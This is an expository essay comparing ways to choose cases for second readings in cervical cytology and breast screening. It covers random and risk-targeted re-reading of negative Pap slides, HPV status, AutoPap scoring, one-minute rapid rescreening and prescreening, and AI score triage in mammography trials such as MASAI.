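If a cytotechnologist misses 10 percent of abnormal slides, about 1 in 190 of the slides reported as negative will be wrong at a clinic where 5 percent of slides are abnormal, compared with 1 in 24 at a clinic where 30 percent are. The cytotechnologist is equally careful with both clinics' slides, but a reviewer will find about eight times as many misses per hour by re-reading the high-risk clinic's negatives.

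It is hard to tell which cases contain misses before re-reading them. For clues, a laboratory may have information about the patient or her clinic, the result of another test, or a machine that can score the slide.

### Patients and clinics with more disease

The simplest way to choose which cases to re-read is to use information the laboratory already holds. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998), a study in *Acta Cytologica*, grouped Pap tests by which of 11 clinical sources had sent them. Squamous lesions and cancers made up between 0 and 43 percent of the slides, depending on the source. The researchers then re-read all the negatives from sources where more than 20 percent of slides had been abnormal (counting uncertain changes), plus 5 percent of the negatives from everywhere else. The false-negative fraction in this targeted group was 5.9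 percent, compared with 3 percent when they re-read a random tenth of all negatives.

Targeted re-reading appears to have found twice as many misses, but it may also have required more work. The amount of re-reading under this rule depends on the share of the laboratory's negatives that comes from high-risk clinics. If they supply 5 percent, the laboratory re-reads just under 10 percent of all negatives, about the federal minimum. If they supply 20 percent, it re-reads 24 percent. "False-negative fraction" can also mean two things. If it means misses per slide re-read, the targeted reviewers did find twice as many misses for each slide they re-read. If it means misses as a share of all abnormal slides, as in CDC's false-negative rate, then re-reading more slides would raise it even if they were chosen at random.

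A patient's history seems to be a better guide than her clinic to which smears are worth re-reading. *Cost effectiveness of rescreening cervicovaginal smears* (Raab et al., 1999) used follow-up data for 16,188 re-read smears. High-grade dysplasia turned up in 0.40 percent of women with a history of cervical disease and 0.04 percent of women without one. A reviewer reading 100 slides a day would find one high-grade lesion every two and a half days in the first group and one every five working weeks in the second.

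They then used a decision model to compare re-reading 15 percent of smears with re-reading none. Each extra year of life cost $2,980 for women with a history and $386,890 for women without. The first figure is low for medical care, and the second is far more than most health systems would pay. The costs differ by a factor of 130, but the rates of high-grade disease differ only by a factor of 10. The rest of the gap must come from other parts of the model, perhaps its assumptions about how often a missed lesion turns into cancer before the next test. The tenfold difference is more reliable because it comes from counting lesions.

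Raab and colleagues concluded that laboratories could re-read only the smears of women with a history of cervical disease, saving more than $11.2 million a year nationally without seriously compromising care. The federal requirement for random selection rules this out. The medical objection is that the 0.04 percent rate among women without a history, though small, applies to a large group. If fewer than one woman in 11 has a history, most of the missed high-grade lesions will be in women whose smears nobody re-reads.

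### A second test on the same woman

An HPV test gives the laboratory more recent information than a patient's history does. If a woman carries a high-risk type of the virus and her Pap test is negative, the infection may not have changed any cells, or the cytotechnologist may have overlooked abnormal ones.

Sturgis, Schaaf and Tickman (2013), in *Focused rescreening of NILM Pap slides from women ≥30 years of age*, tested this at CellNetix, an American pathology company. ("NILM" is the formal term for a negative Pap test.) Cytotechnologists re-read the slides from 386 consecutive negative tests of HPV-positive women aged 30 or over, all from the last four months of 2009. Two of the authors, both pathologists, decided the final result for any slide that now looked abnormal. The comparison group was the company's routine quality control.

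| | HPV-positive negatives | Routine quality control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slides re-read | 386 | 20,580 |
| Raised to uncertain change or worse | 50 (12.9%) | 427 (2.1%) |
| Raised to LSIL or worse | 11 (2.9%) | 52 (0.3%) |
| Slides re-read for each LSIL or worse | 35 | 396 |

A reviewer would need about a third of a day to find a definite lesion among the HPV-positive slides, compared with about four days in the routine group. Because the HPV-positive rate is based on only eleven lesions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5 percent, but even 1.4 percent is more than five times the routine rate. The routine group covered 21 percent of the year's cases, about twice the legal minimum, and included slides picked out by a machine and slides from women with a high-risk history. The difference might have been larger against a purely random sample.

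An important weakness, which Sturgis and colleagues acknowledge, is that everyone who re-read these slides knew the woman had tested positive for HPV. A reviewer who expects to find something will more readily call a doubtful cell abnormal. This could affect LSIL as well as the uncertain grades, because LSIL is partly defined by the signs of HPV infection. A laboratory could remove the bias by mixing HPV-positive and HPV-negative slides and hiding the test results until the reviewers had finished. Until one does, the elevenfold difference is best treated as an upper estimate of how much the test helps to locate misses, though I doubt that expectation alone could account for all of it.

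Under primary HPV screening, nearly all slides come from HPV-positive women, so HPV status no longer helps a laboratory choose which ones to re-read. The laboratory must either re-read every slide first read as negative or choose among them some other way.

### AutoPap and the machine-chosen tenth

A woman's history and HPV status show how likely she is to have a lesion, but not whether abnormal cells reached her slide. NeoPath's AutoPap analysed the slides themselves. It took conventional smears that a cytotechnologist had already read as negative and scored each one for how likely it was to be abnormal. The laboratory set a threshold that selected roughly the top tenth of scores, and a cytotechnologist re-read those slides by hand.

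The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical devices in the United States, approved the machine on 29 September 1995, seven months after NeoPath applied. FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) limited its use to satisfactory conventional smears already classified as normal, and stated that the machine was not intended to replace the separate re-reading of slides from high-risk patients. In Vivo's *Smear Campaign*, a trade-press article from spring 1996, reported that the Medicare agency agreed that March to let laboratories use AutoPap in place of random selection. The agency allowed this even though the machine's top tenth is far from a random sample.

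The main trial was by Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*. The first author worked for NeoPath. At six centres, cytotechnologists re-read daily blocks of up to 150 consecutive negatives, whatever score the machine gave them, and this full re-reading supplied the list of misses. Across 14,914 slides, the top tenth by score contained 35 percent of all the misses and 52 percent of those that were LSIL or worse. Compared with a random tenth, that is an enrichment of about 3.5 for all misses and 5.2 for definite lesions, out of a possible 10. (The cytotechnologists will have overlooked some misses in turn, and nobody can say where the machine ranked those.)

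In a companion paper, Patten and colleagues (1997) examined how the machine ranked slides already known to be abnormal. Five centres ran archived and current positive slides through AutoPap, along with matched negatives.

| Known result | Archived slides in the top tenth | Current slides in the top tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain squamous change | not tested | 37.6% of 205 |
| Uncertain glandular change | 33.7% of 243 | 27.3% of 22 |
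| LSIL | 57.0% of 412 | 53.7% of 410 |
| HSIL | 81.6% of 385 | 80.7% of 202 |
| Cancer | 77.7% of 139 | 62.5% of 8 |

The machine was best at the lesions that screening most needs to catch. But people had found most of these slides without its help, and the slides people miss may be harder for a machine too. The two papers allow a rough check. If missed lesions were no harder for AutoPap than known ones, it should have put between about 55 percent (the LSIL figure) and about 81 percent (the HSIL figure) of them in its top tenth. It put 52 percent there, so the missed lesions were probably a little harder.

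NeoPath advertised that AutoPap improved on random selection by up to fivefold, and by eightfold for biopsy-confirmed precancers and cancers. A rival company, Neuromedical Systems, told In Vivo that AutoPap would raise a laboratory's detection of abnormal slides by only 2 to 4 percent. The two companies accused each other of misleading customers, but both claims can be true because missed slides are a small share of all abnormal slides. If a laboratory receives 100 abnormal slides and misses 10, a random tenth of its negatives would contain about one of those misses, and AutoPap's tenth would contain between three and five. Even if the reviewers spotted every miss they re-read, the laboratory would find 91 abnormal slides with random re-reading and perhaps 94 with AutoPap, a gain of about 3 percent.

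Papnet, made by Neuromedical Systems, scanned a slide, picked the 128 cells most likely to be abnormal and displayed them for a cytotechnologist to judge. This helped the reviewer decide where to look on a slide, but somebody still had to decide which slides to send. The company left that choice to doctors, patients and insurers, and expected women to pay about $35 for the Papnet review. This is a poor way to choose cases, because a woman's ability to pay has little to do with whether a screener missed something on her slide.

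*Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears* (Marshall et al., 1999) described AutoPap in everyday use. Between March and August 1997, a laboratory read 31,240 smears as negative. It re-read 7,965 of them, chosen because of their AutoPap score or because the patient was at high risk, and found 353 abnormal, including 59 LSILs and 13 HSILs. The year before, the laboratory had re-read a random 10 percent of negative smears plus those from high-risk patients. The paper reported that, adjusted for volume, the new system caught 2.3 times as many uncertain changes, 2.8 times as many LSILs and 5.6 times as many HSILs.

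Some of these gains may have come simply from re-reading more slides. The laboratory re-read about a quarter of its negatives in 1997. If the earlier review covered not much more than a tenth, and if the adjustment was for smears received rather than smears re-read, then re-reading 2.5 times as many slides at random would have found about 2.5 times as many misses. That would account for the increases in uncertain changes and LSILs, but not for the 5.6-fold rise in HSIL. AutoPap was especially good at ranking high-grade slides in the company's trial, so it makes sense that the clearest gain was in HSIL. However, thirteen cases is a small number, and the laboratory compared two periods rather than two randomly assigned groups.

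Using a machine to choose which slides to re-read also costs money, because the machine has to score every negative slide to find the top tenth, and NeoPath planned to charge by the slide. The medical director of SmithKline Beecham Clinical Laboratories, one of the three national chains, complained to In Vivo that the new technologies only supplemented existing work, "so there is an added cost". A laboratory could catch several times as many misses for the same labour, but the advantage would be smaller for the same budget.

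AutoPap later became FocalPoint, and in 1998 FDA widened its approved use to include clearing some slides with no human reading. Kaiser's regional laboratories in northern California adopted it and kept using it to choose slides for quality control. In *How Pap test automation is playing out* (Titus, 2006), their medical director, Gene Pawlick, said that when the laboratory's computer pulled slides at random, most of the re-read cases were negative. With the machine's ranking, Kaiser pulled negatives from what he called "the danger zone" and found more missed cases.

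If a laboratory re-reads only the top-ranked tenth of slides, a batch with unusually many abnormal slides can push some of them below the cut, which would not happen with a fixed risk category. Titus reports that FDA gave a similar reason for keeping high-risk women's slides off the machine. Some users objected that this denied the patients in most danger what the laboratories considered their most sensitive method. One argued that abnormal slides would be crowded out only if a run contained far more of them than laboratories normally see. He was probably right about ordinary screening work, but a specialist clinic like the 43 percent source in the 1998 study could send about four times as many abnormal slides as the top tenth can hold.

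### Sending disagreements to a reviewer

In radiology, software can do more than rank cases. It can read a finished scan, compare its findings with the radiologist's report, and send the case to a second radiologist only if the two conflict, so cases where they agree take no more human time.

Re-reading the scans that software flags as likely errors can find more misses than re-reading the same number at random. In a made-up example, radiologists report 10,000 chest scans as free of lung nodules, but 50 of them contain a nodule that matters. The software flags 40 of those 50, along with 5 percent of the clear scans, or about 500. The reviewer re-reads roughly 540 scans and finds a miss in one of every 13 or 14, for a total of 40. A random sample of the same size would contain about three. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1 percent, the reviewer would have only about 140 scans to re-read, and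 nearly 30 percent of them would contain a nodule. The false-alarm rate has such a large effect on the reviewer's workload because the radiologists were right about the vast majority of scans, so even a low rate produces most of the flagged cases.

It also matters how many of the radiologists' misses the software can flag, which can differ from how many lesions it flags overall. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* roughly measured both in Norwegian breast screening, comparing an old and a new version of Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The new version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, up from 87.1 percent with the old version. For interval cancers, which come to light after a clear screen and before the next one is due, the share was 44.5 percent with the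 new version and 45.0 percent with the old. So the upgrade only made the software better at spotting cancers that radiologists were already finding.

Not every interval cancer is a reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists could see signs of cancer in 37 (31 percent). The other 82 showed nothing a human reader could find, either because the tumour had grown since or because it did not show up. This limits what re-reading can achieve when software and the radiologist disagree. If software flags a scan for a reason that no radiologist can see, the reviewer will most likely confirm the original report.

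The best evidence on having people review disagreements between software and radiologists comes from breast screening. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score passed a set threshold, the scan went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a later study of the same idea, reports that this triple reading did better than conventional reading. ScreenTrustCAD also found that the software plus one radiologist performed comparably to two radiologists and gave fewer false positives, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. A French project is even closer to the re-reading of negative Pap tests, because it runs software on mammograms that radiologists have already classed as normal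 or benign, as Yao and Chae (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*.

### Using a score to choose between one reader and two

Unlike American Pap testing, European breast screening has two radiologists read every mammogram as standard, so the question there is which second readings a programme can safely drop. The routine second reading takes a lot of work for each extra cancer it finds. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about 2,300 second readings, or about 45 hours of work at the paper's assumed speed of 50 mammograms an hour.

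Their paper was the first report from MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with the AI program Transpara. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read scans that scored from 1 to 9, and two read scans that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to switch on the marks only after looking at the images. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1 percent of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

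*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, the trial's main outcome.

| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
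| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 percent less reading in the AI group than under standard double reading, and found 29 percent more cancers. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings in the AI group, compared with 2.4 under double reading. The false-positive rate was nearly the same in both groups.

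Lång and colleagues found that, among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the program gave 7.2 percent of scans a score of 10. These scans contained 208 of the 244 cancers found at screening, or 85 percent, and the top 1.2 percent of scans contained more than half. Radiologists found six cancers in the more than 30,000 scans that scored 1 to 7. The share of scans that got a second reading was therefore slightly smaller than the tenth of negative Pap tests that American laboratories must re-read, but it included most of the cancers found.

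Some of that 85 percent may be self-fulfilling, because two people looked at the high-scoring scans and knew the scores were high. In retrospective studies, where the score could not influence anybody, 87 to 90 percent of screen-detected cancers fell in the same top group, which suggests that the effect is small. Only 45 percent of interval cancers fell in that group. The score is much better at finding cancers than at finding radiologists' mistakes, which are the main target when a programme chooses cases for a second reading.

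The 76 extra cancers must have come from the marks on the images, the effect of seeing the score, or chance, because taking a second reader away from more than 90 percent of scans cannot by itself find more cancers. The trial tested the whole package, so its results cannot separate these explanations. If double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, dropping it for everyone in the AI group would have missed about 23 cancers, and dropping it only for the lower scores should have missed fewer. The rest of the package more than made up for any loss. A department that copied the triage but switched off the marks and hid the scores should not expect to find 29 percent more cancers.

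The interval cancers give weaker support than some headlines suggested. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a republished press release from The Lancet, says that AI reduced these diagnoses by 12 percent. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18 percent. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20 percent worse, and they did so by a narrow margin. That is still a valuable result for a scheme that removes nearly half of the reading. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive only.

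The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. It rose mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. The AI group had 420 cancers in total and the other group 355, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal. Chance may explain part of the difference. Screening in the AI group may also have found some cancers early that would otherwise have surfaced after the two years of follow-up, which would be good for those women. Or it may have found some cancers that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer did not increase,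 which is some reassurance about that last possibility. The next screening rounds should settle this, because if AI merely found cancers earlier, later rounds should find fewer in the AI group.

MASAI took place in one country with one make of mammography machine and one AI program, and nearly all of its radiologists were experienced. Their experience matters particularly for selection, because a programme that gives most scans a single reading depends heavily on that reader's skill. The Straits Times reported in *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that the researchers are still working out whether the approach is worth its cost.

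Other studies with weaker designs support the same conclusion. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, cites two non-randomised studies in which AI support raised cancer detection by 17 and 18 percent. In one of them, it also cut reading by 34 percent. Yao and Chae discuss a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms, which estimated that software could reduce human reading by about 70 percent if radiologists read only the high-risk scans. The scheme would have missed 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening. Dropping the second reading of every scan would save only half the work, so a saving of 70 percent means many women's scans would get no human reading. That is a much bigger change than the one MASAI tested, and an estimate from old scans is weak evidence for it.

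*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a larger trial, now under way in Britain, that will test whether software can replace the second radiologist in a study of 700,000 women at 30 screening sites. The software would itself be the second reader, whereas in MASAI software was used to decide which women got a second human reader. Somebody will presumably still have to settle the scans on which the software and the radiologist disagree, and if so, the remaining human review will go to those scans.

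## The case for a brief second look at every case

Random and targeted review both leave most cases with a single reading. In the 1990s, British cytology laboratories instead gave every slide that a screener had called negative a second look of about a minute. By 1999, all laboratories in Wales and 96 percent of those in England did this, according to *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020). *Laboratory Organisation* (NHS Cancer Screening Programmes, 2003), a guide for English laboratory managers, recommended the brief look over a full re-reading of a random tenth of slides.

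A brief second look at every slide is appealing partly because it is fairer. Utagawa and colleagues, who compared the two methods in São Paulo, asked of re-reading a random tenth, "why do only 10% of women receive this level of care?" But the main argument is that a brief look at every slide will catch more missed lesions than a full re-reading of a random tenth if it is more than a tenth as sensitive as a full re-reading. A one-minute look seems to be far more sensitive than that.

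### How a one-minute look works

Rapid rescreening, which British laboratories also call rapid review, comes after the full reading. A second screener looks at each negative slide for roughly 30 to 120 seconds at low magnification, without trying to reach a diagnosis. In São Paulo, reviewers stopped as soon as they saw anything suspicious and sent the slide for another full reading.

Nobody can examine a whole slide properly in a minute, so reviewers need a rule about what to skip. Montemor, Roteli-Martins and colleagues (2007) compared three techniques in *Whole, Turret and Step Methods of Rapid Rescreening*. In the whole technique, the reviewer sweeps quickly back and forth across the entire slide. In the turret technique, the reviewer alternates horizontal and vertical runs, like the outline of battlements. In the step technique, the path resembles a staircase. Turret and step paths miss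 much of the slide, but the reviewer moves at normal reading speed and has a fair chance of recognising any abnormal cells along the way.

Two teams of experienced Brazilian cytologists tried all three techniques on the same 1,000 consecutive slides, at one minute a slide. One team had practised for three months, while the other had only a short introduction. Pathologists judged just under 60 of the slides abnormal.

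| Technique | Trained team: abnormal slides flagged | Trained team: normal slides flagged | Untrained team: abnormal slides flagged | Untrained team: normal slides flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole | 46.6% | 7.7% | 38.6% | 3.6% |
| Turret | 47.4% | 5.2% | 31.6% | 2.1% |
| Step | 50.9% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 3.5% |

There were so few abnormal slides that the differences between the trained team's techniques could easily be due to chance. The trained team also raised more false alarms, so it may have been more willing to flag slides rather than better at seeing abnormal cells. Most of the slides that both teams overlooked showed only uncertain changes. The trained team flagged all eight high-grade lesions with every technique, and the untrained team never missed more than one.

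NHS Cancer Screening Programmes settled on the step technique at 60 seconds, but in practice each slide takes longer. English laboratories managed about 41 slides an hour, or nearly a minute and a half each. Utagawa and colleagues timed the whole job, including recording the result and changing the slide, and found that it took between one and a half and just over four minutes. There is little point in a brief look that takes four minutes, because an American screener working at the legal maximum rate reads a slide in full in just under five.

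### A minute for every slide against a full reading for a tenth

The English guide's preference was based on a meta-analysis of 14 studies of rapid rescreening. In those studies, reviewers changed 0.18 percent of the slides from negative to abnormal (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.21). They found a squamous lesion of either grade on 0.07 percent and a high-grade lesion on 0.02 percent (0.01 to 0.03). Seven of the 14 papers also reported older results from full re-readings of random samples, and the meta-analysis pooled these to estimate what a laboratory would find by re-reading a tenth of its negatives in full. The table applies the estimates to 100,000 negative slides.

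| | Brief look at all 100,000 | Full re-reading of a random 10,000 | Brief look's catch as a share of what full re-reading of all 100,000 would find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any abnormality | 180 | 38 | 47% |
| LSIL or HSIL | 70 | 12 or 13 | 56% |
| HSIL | 20 | 2 or 3 | 79% |

A minute's look at every slide finds 4.7 times as many abnormal slides and 7.9 times as many high-grade lesions as fully re-reading a random tenth. Fully re-reading every slide should find ten times as many as re-reading a tenth, so the last column shows that the minute's look finds about half of the abnormal slides that a full second reading would, and nearly four-fifths of the high-grade lesions. The high-grade figure is shaky because it depends on a handful of cases and compares readings from different periods, but it would have to be nearly eight times too high for the random tenth to catch as many.

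The brief look also takes more work. By the English guide's timings, a laboratory needs about 145 minutes to look briefly at 100 negatives, plus perhaps half an hour to read the two or three flagged slides in full. Re-reading ten slides in full takes 120 minutes, at 12 minutes each, which allows for breaks and other duties. Per hour of work, the brief look still finds about three times as many abnormal slides as full re-reading, and five times as many high-grade lesions. If a full reading took only five minutes, as it can in the United States, the brief look would find about one and a half times as many abnormal slides per hour and two and a half times as many high-grade lesions.

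These estimates can be roughly compared with results for AutoPap, the machine that picked out the most suspicious tenth of negative slides. In its manufacturer's trial, that tenth contained 52 percent of the missed lesions that were LSIL or worse, while a brief look at every slide would find an estimated 56 percent. For all abnormalities, the figures are 35 percent for AutoPap and 47 percent for the brief look. The laboratories and readers were different, so the small gap for LSIL or worse means little. A laboratory that can't afford the machine could apparently do about as well by having someone spend a minute on each slide.

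Individual laboratories reported similar results. *Role of re-screening of cervical smears in internal quality control* (Baker, Melcher and Smith, 1995) described the rapid rescreening of 117,890 negative smears between June 1990 and December 1994. Rapid rescreening detected far more missed lesions than either a random 10 percent review or a full second reading of slides chosen on clinical grounds. At the pooled rates, rapidly rescreening that many slides would find about 210 abnormal ones, including about 24 with high-grade lesions, while reviewing a random tenth would find about 45, including about three with high-grade lesions. The English guide cited the paper when it questioned whether laboratories should keep double-reading slides from high-risk patients.

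*Rapid rescreening of cervical smears as a quality-control method* describes another laboratory that briefly re-examined 33,976 smears in a year and altered 219 reports. Only 23 of those 219 smears were dyskaryotic, the British term for having cells with the abnormal nuclei typical of precancer. The 23 were 0.07 percent of all the smears re-examined, the same as the pooled rate for squamous lesions. About nine in ten of the altered reports involved something less serious, so citing all 219 corrections would make the method sound much more valuable than it was.

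Utagawa and colleagues' counts are harder to interpret. Their reviewers looked briefly at 3,067 negative slides and read 370 of them again in full.

| | Brief look | Full re-reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slides | 3,067 | 370 |
| Found abnormal | 77 (2.5%) | 22 (5.9%) |
| Found to be HSIL | 5 (0.16%) | 4 (1.1%) |

The paper favours the brief look and dismisses the 10 percent review because the brief look found three and a half times as many abnormal slides in total. But the brief look found only five high-grade lesions, while the full readers found four in an eighth as many slides. If the full readers' sample was typical, the 3,067 slides contained about 33 high-grade lesions and the brief look missed most of them, a far worse result than the pooled 79 percent. The sample may not have been typical, since all 22 abnormal slides the full readers found were among the 198 prepared from liquid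 and none were among the 172 conventional smears. With so few high-grade lesions, the study can't overturn the meta-analysis, but it supports the brief look less clearly than the paper suggests.

### What a quick look costs the people doing it

A brief look can't show that a slide is normal, and it makes a laboratory's first readers seem better than they are. The pooled figures from rapid rescreening give those readers a false-negative rate of 2 percent, well below CDC's floor of 5 percent for manual screening. Defenders can accept both points because they value the method for catching serious lesions, and it only has to do better than a full second reading that 90 percent of slides never get.

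False alarms are common. In the meta-analysis, only about 9 percent of the slides that reviewers flagged were abnormal, so a laboratory does ten unnecessary full readings for each one that changes a result. In São Paulo, 188 of 297 flagged slides, or 63 percent, stayed negative. False alarms matter less here than in a test that reports straight to patients, because somebody reads the flagged slide in full before the woman hears anything. They do take staff time, and how much depends heavily on how readily reviewers flag slides. If reviewers flagged 8 percent of normal slides, as Montemor and colleagues' trained team nearly did with the whole technique, the extra full readings would take over an hour and a half for every 100 slides, about two-thirds as long as the brief looks.

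The work is also very dull. NHS Cancer Screening Programmes limited each person to 50 rapid reviews a day and called for a break of at least 20 minutes after no more than two hours at the microscope. At the pooled rates, someone who reviews 50 negatives a day will find an abnormal slide about once every 11 working days and a high-grade lesion about once every 100. It is hard to stay alert for something that rare. Castanon reports that at least two Welsh laboratories mixed known abnormal slides in with the negatives. This tested whether reviewers were paying attention and may have helped them stay alert.

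A screener who knows that a colleague will look at every negative may also read less carefully, trusting the colleague to catch anything important. A laboratory can't detect this from the yield of rapid rescreening, because the yield would rise if the first readings got worse. A small decline in the first readings could cancel the benefit of the review. Suppose reviewers catch half of all misses, and the misses they catch come to 2 percent of all abnormal slides, as in the meta-analysis. If the first readers then start to miss an extra 4 percent of abnormal slides, the laboratory will report as many false negatives as it would with no review. Reviewing every slide could also make screeners more careful, since a colleague is much more likely to find a given mistake than under a 10 percent review. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether screeners hear about their mistakes.

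### Putting the brief look first

Rapid prescreening puts the brief look first. A screener looks briefly at every new slide, records whether it seems abnormal, and passes it to a colleague, who reads it in full before seeing the first screener's verdict. If the two disagree, someone reads the slide again in full.

The full reader now comes last and has nobody to rely on. The colleague who takes the brief look may still be tempted to be careless, but the woman gets the same full reading she would have had without a second look. Prescreening is also less monotonous, because the pile still includes the plainly abnormal slides. In the English guide's model, 8 slides in 100 are abnormal, so someone who prescreens 50 a day would see about four abnormal ones. Because the prescreener's verdict is independent of the full reader's, the laboratory can use it to estimate how many abnormal slides each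 full reader misses.

The change adds almost no staff time. By the guide's estimate, 100 new slides take 1,465 minutes of staff time with rapid review of the negatives and 1,477 minutes with prescreening. Two full readings of every slide would take 2,508 minutes, 71 percent more than the recommended rapid review.

Arbyn, Schenck and colleagues (2003), in *Metaanalysis of the accuracy of rapid prescreening relative to full screening*, pooled six studies. Prescreeners flagged 65 percent of all abnormal slides and 86 percent of those with a high-grade lesion or worse, while wrongly flagging about 3 percent of normal slides. They found more when they looked for longer and less when their workload was heavier. The full reader also caught nearly all of the abnormal slides that prescreeners flagged. Only 2.8 percent of all abnormal slides (confidence interval 0 to 5.8 percent) were caught by the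 prescreener and missed by the full reader. Arbyn and colleagues considered this gain comparable to what rapid rescreening adds.

Rapid prescreening did far better at one Brazilian clinic. In *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review, and clinical risk criteria*, Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008) tested the three methods on the same year's work, a total of 6,135 smears. Prescreening found 132 false negatives, while full re-reading found 32 among negatives chosen by clinical risk and seven in a random tenth. Prescreening took as long as the risk-based review and twice as long as the random one, so per hour it found about four times as many misses as the risk-based review and about nine times as many as the random one.

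The clinic's full readers caught only 71.3 percent of abnormal smears on their own, and prescreening raised that to 92.2 percent. Those figures imply about 630 abnormal smears, of which the full readers missed about 180. A random tenth of the negatives should have contained about 18 of those misses. The reviewers found seven, so they overlooked more than half. The 92.2 percent is probably too high, because an abnormal smear that every method missed would have been counted as normal. Prescreening caught an additional 21 percent of all abnormal smears at this clinic, but only 2.8 percent in the pooled studies. A laboratory with good first readers should expect a gain closer to the lower figure.

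*Rapid prescreen of cervical liquid-based cytology preparations*, which tested one-minute prescreening of slides at an academic medical center, notes that laboratories in Europe and Canada had used rapid methods but that the United States had not accepted them. American laboratories must do the federal 10 percent review whatever other checks they use, so a brief look at every case would be extra work.

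### Two full readings of every mammogram

In radiology, the equivalent of reviewing every case is double reading, which is standard in European breast screening. It is practical because mammograms are quick to read. The Swedish MASAI trial assumed 50 readings an hour, or 72 seconds for a full reading, which is less time than an English screener needed for a "brief" look at a Pap slide. Breast screening programmes therefore don't have to choose, as cytology laboratories do, between reviewing every case and reviewing cases thoroughly.

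A second reader is useful partly because radiologists differ so much. According to a workshop summary from the US National Academies, an expert committee found in 2005 that mammography interpretation remained "quite variable" even though the technical quality of the images had improved. Still, the second reading finds few additional cancers, and each one takes about 45 hours of work. Rapid rescreening takes only about 16 hours for each extra abnormal slide, including the full readings of flagged slides, but most of the extra abnormal slides show minor or uncertain changes. Finding an extra high-grade lesion, which is a precancer rather than a cancer, takes nearly 150 hours.

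Double reading can also bring more healthy women back for further tests. In MASAI's double-reading group, about three in four recalls were false alarms, but that figure doesn't show how many recalls the second reader added. That number depends on what a programme does when the readers disagree. Suppose each reader would recall 3 percent of healthy women, and both would recall the same 1 percent. If either reader can order a recall, 5 percent of healthy women come back. If a panel discusses the disagreements and dismisses three-quarters of them, only 2 percent come back, fewer than the 3 percent recalled by a single reader. But the panel may also lose some of the extra detection by dismissing cancers that only one reader noticed.

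A panel of this kind does for mammograms what the full re-reading of flagged slides does for Pap tests. In both systems the second look is brief enough to give everyone, and the slower, more careful review goes to the few cases where two people disagree. Programmes that use AI scores to drop most second readings are trying to save the 45 hours as well.

### After HPV testing

Britain's experience of rapid review comes mostly from a time when every woman's sample was examined under a microscope. Wales began to move away from having a person check every sample before HPV testing replaced the Pap test as the first step. Castanon reports that Wales introduced FocalPoint, AutoPap's successor, in October 2012, and a person then had to check only about 20 percent of the samples that the machine classed as negative.

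Wales switched to testing for HPV first in September 2018. In the financial year of the changeover, cytology fell to 37.5 percent of all screening tests. Only one of the 13 Welsh laboratories that had read slides in 1999 remained. England completed the same switch in December 2019 and now reserves cytology for women who test positive, according to *NHS cervical screening programme good practice guidance for sample takers*. *Cervical screening laboratory HPV testing and cytology services* has replaced the 2003 guide that recommended rapid review. Castanon predicted in 2020 that rapid review might become obsolete once the workload fell far enough.

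A brief second look made sense when laboratories had too many slides to read twice in full. If one woman in ten tests positive for HPV, a laboratory that reads only those women's slides has about a tenth of its old workload. It could then give every negative a full second reading in roughly the time it once needed to re-read a random tenth of its negatives. Those slides are also much more likely to contain a missed lesion. At the American company that re-read negatives from HPV-positive women, one full re-reading in 35 found a definite lesion, compared with one brief look in about 1,400 in the British-style studies.

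## The case for working from errors that later events reveal

In random, targeted and brief second readings, reviewers look for mistakes among cases that are mostly correct. But many serious mistakes come to light without a search, as when a surgeon finds a tumour that the CT report did not mention, or a biopsy shows a precancer in a woman whose last Pap test was negative. Some radiologists and pathologists think second readings should start with these cases, because later events have already shown where to look.

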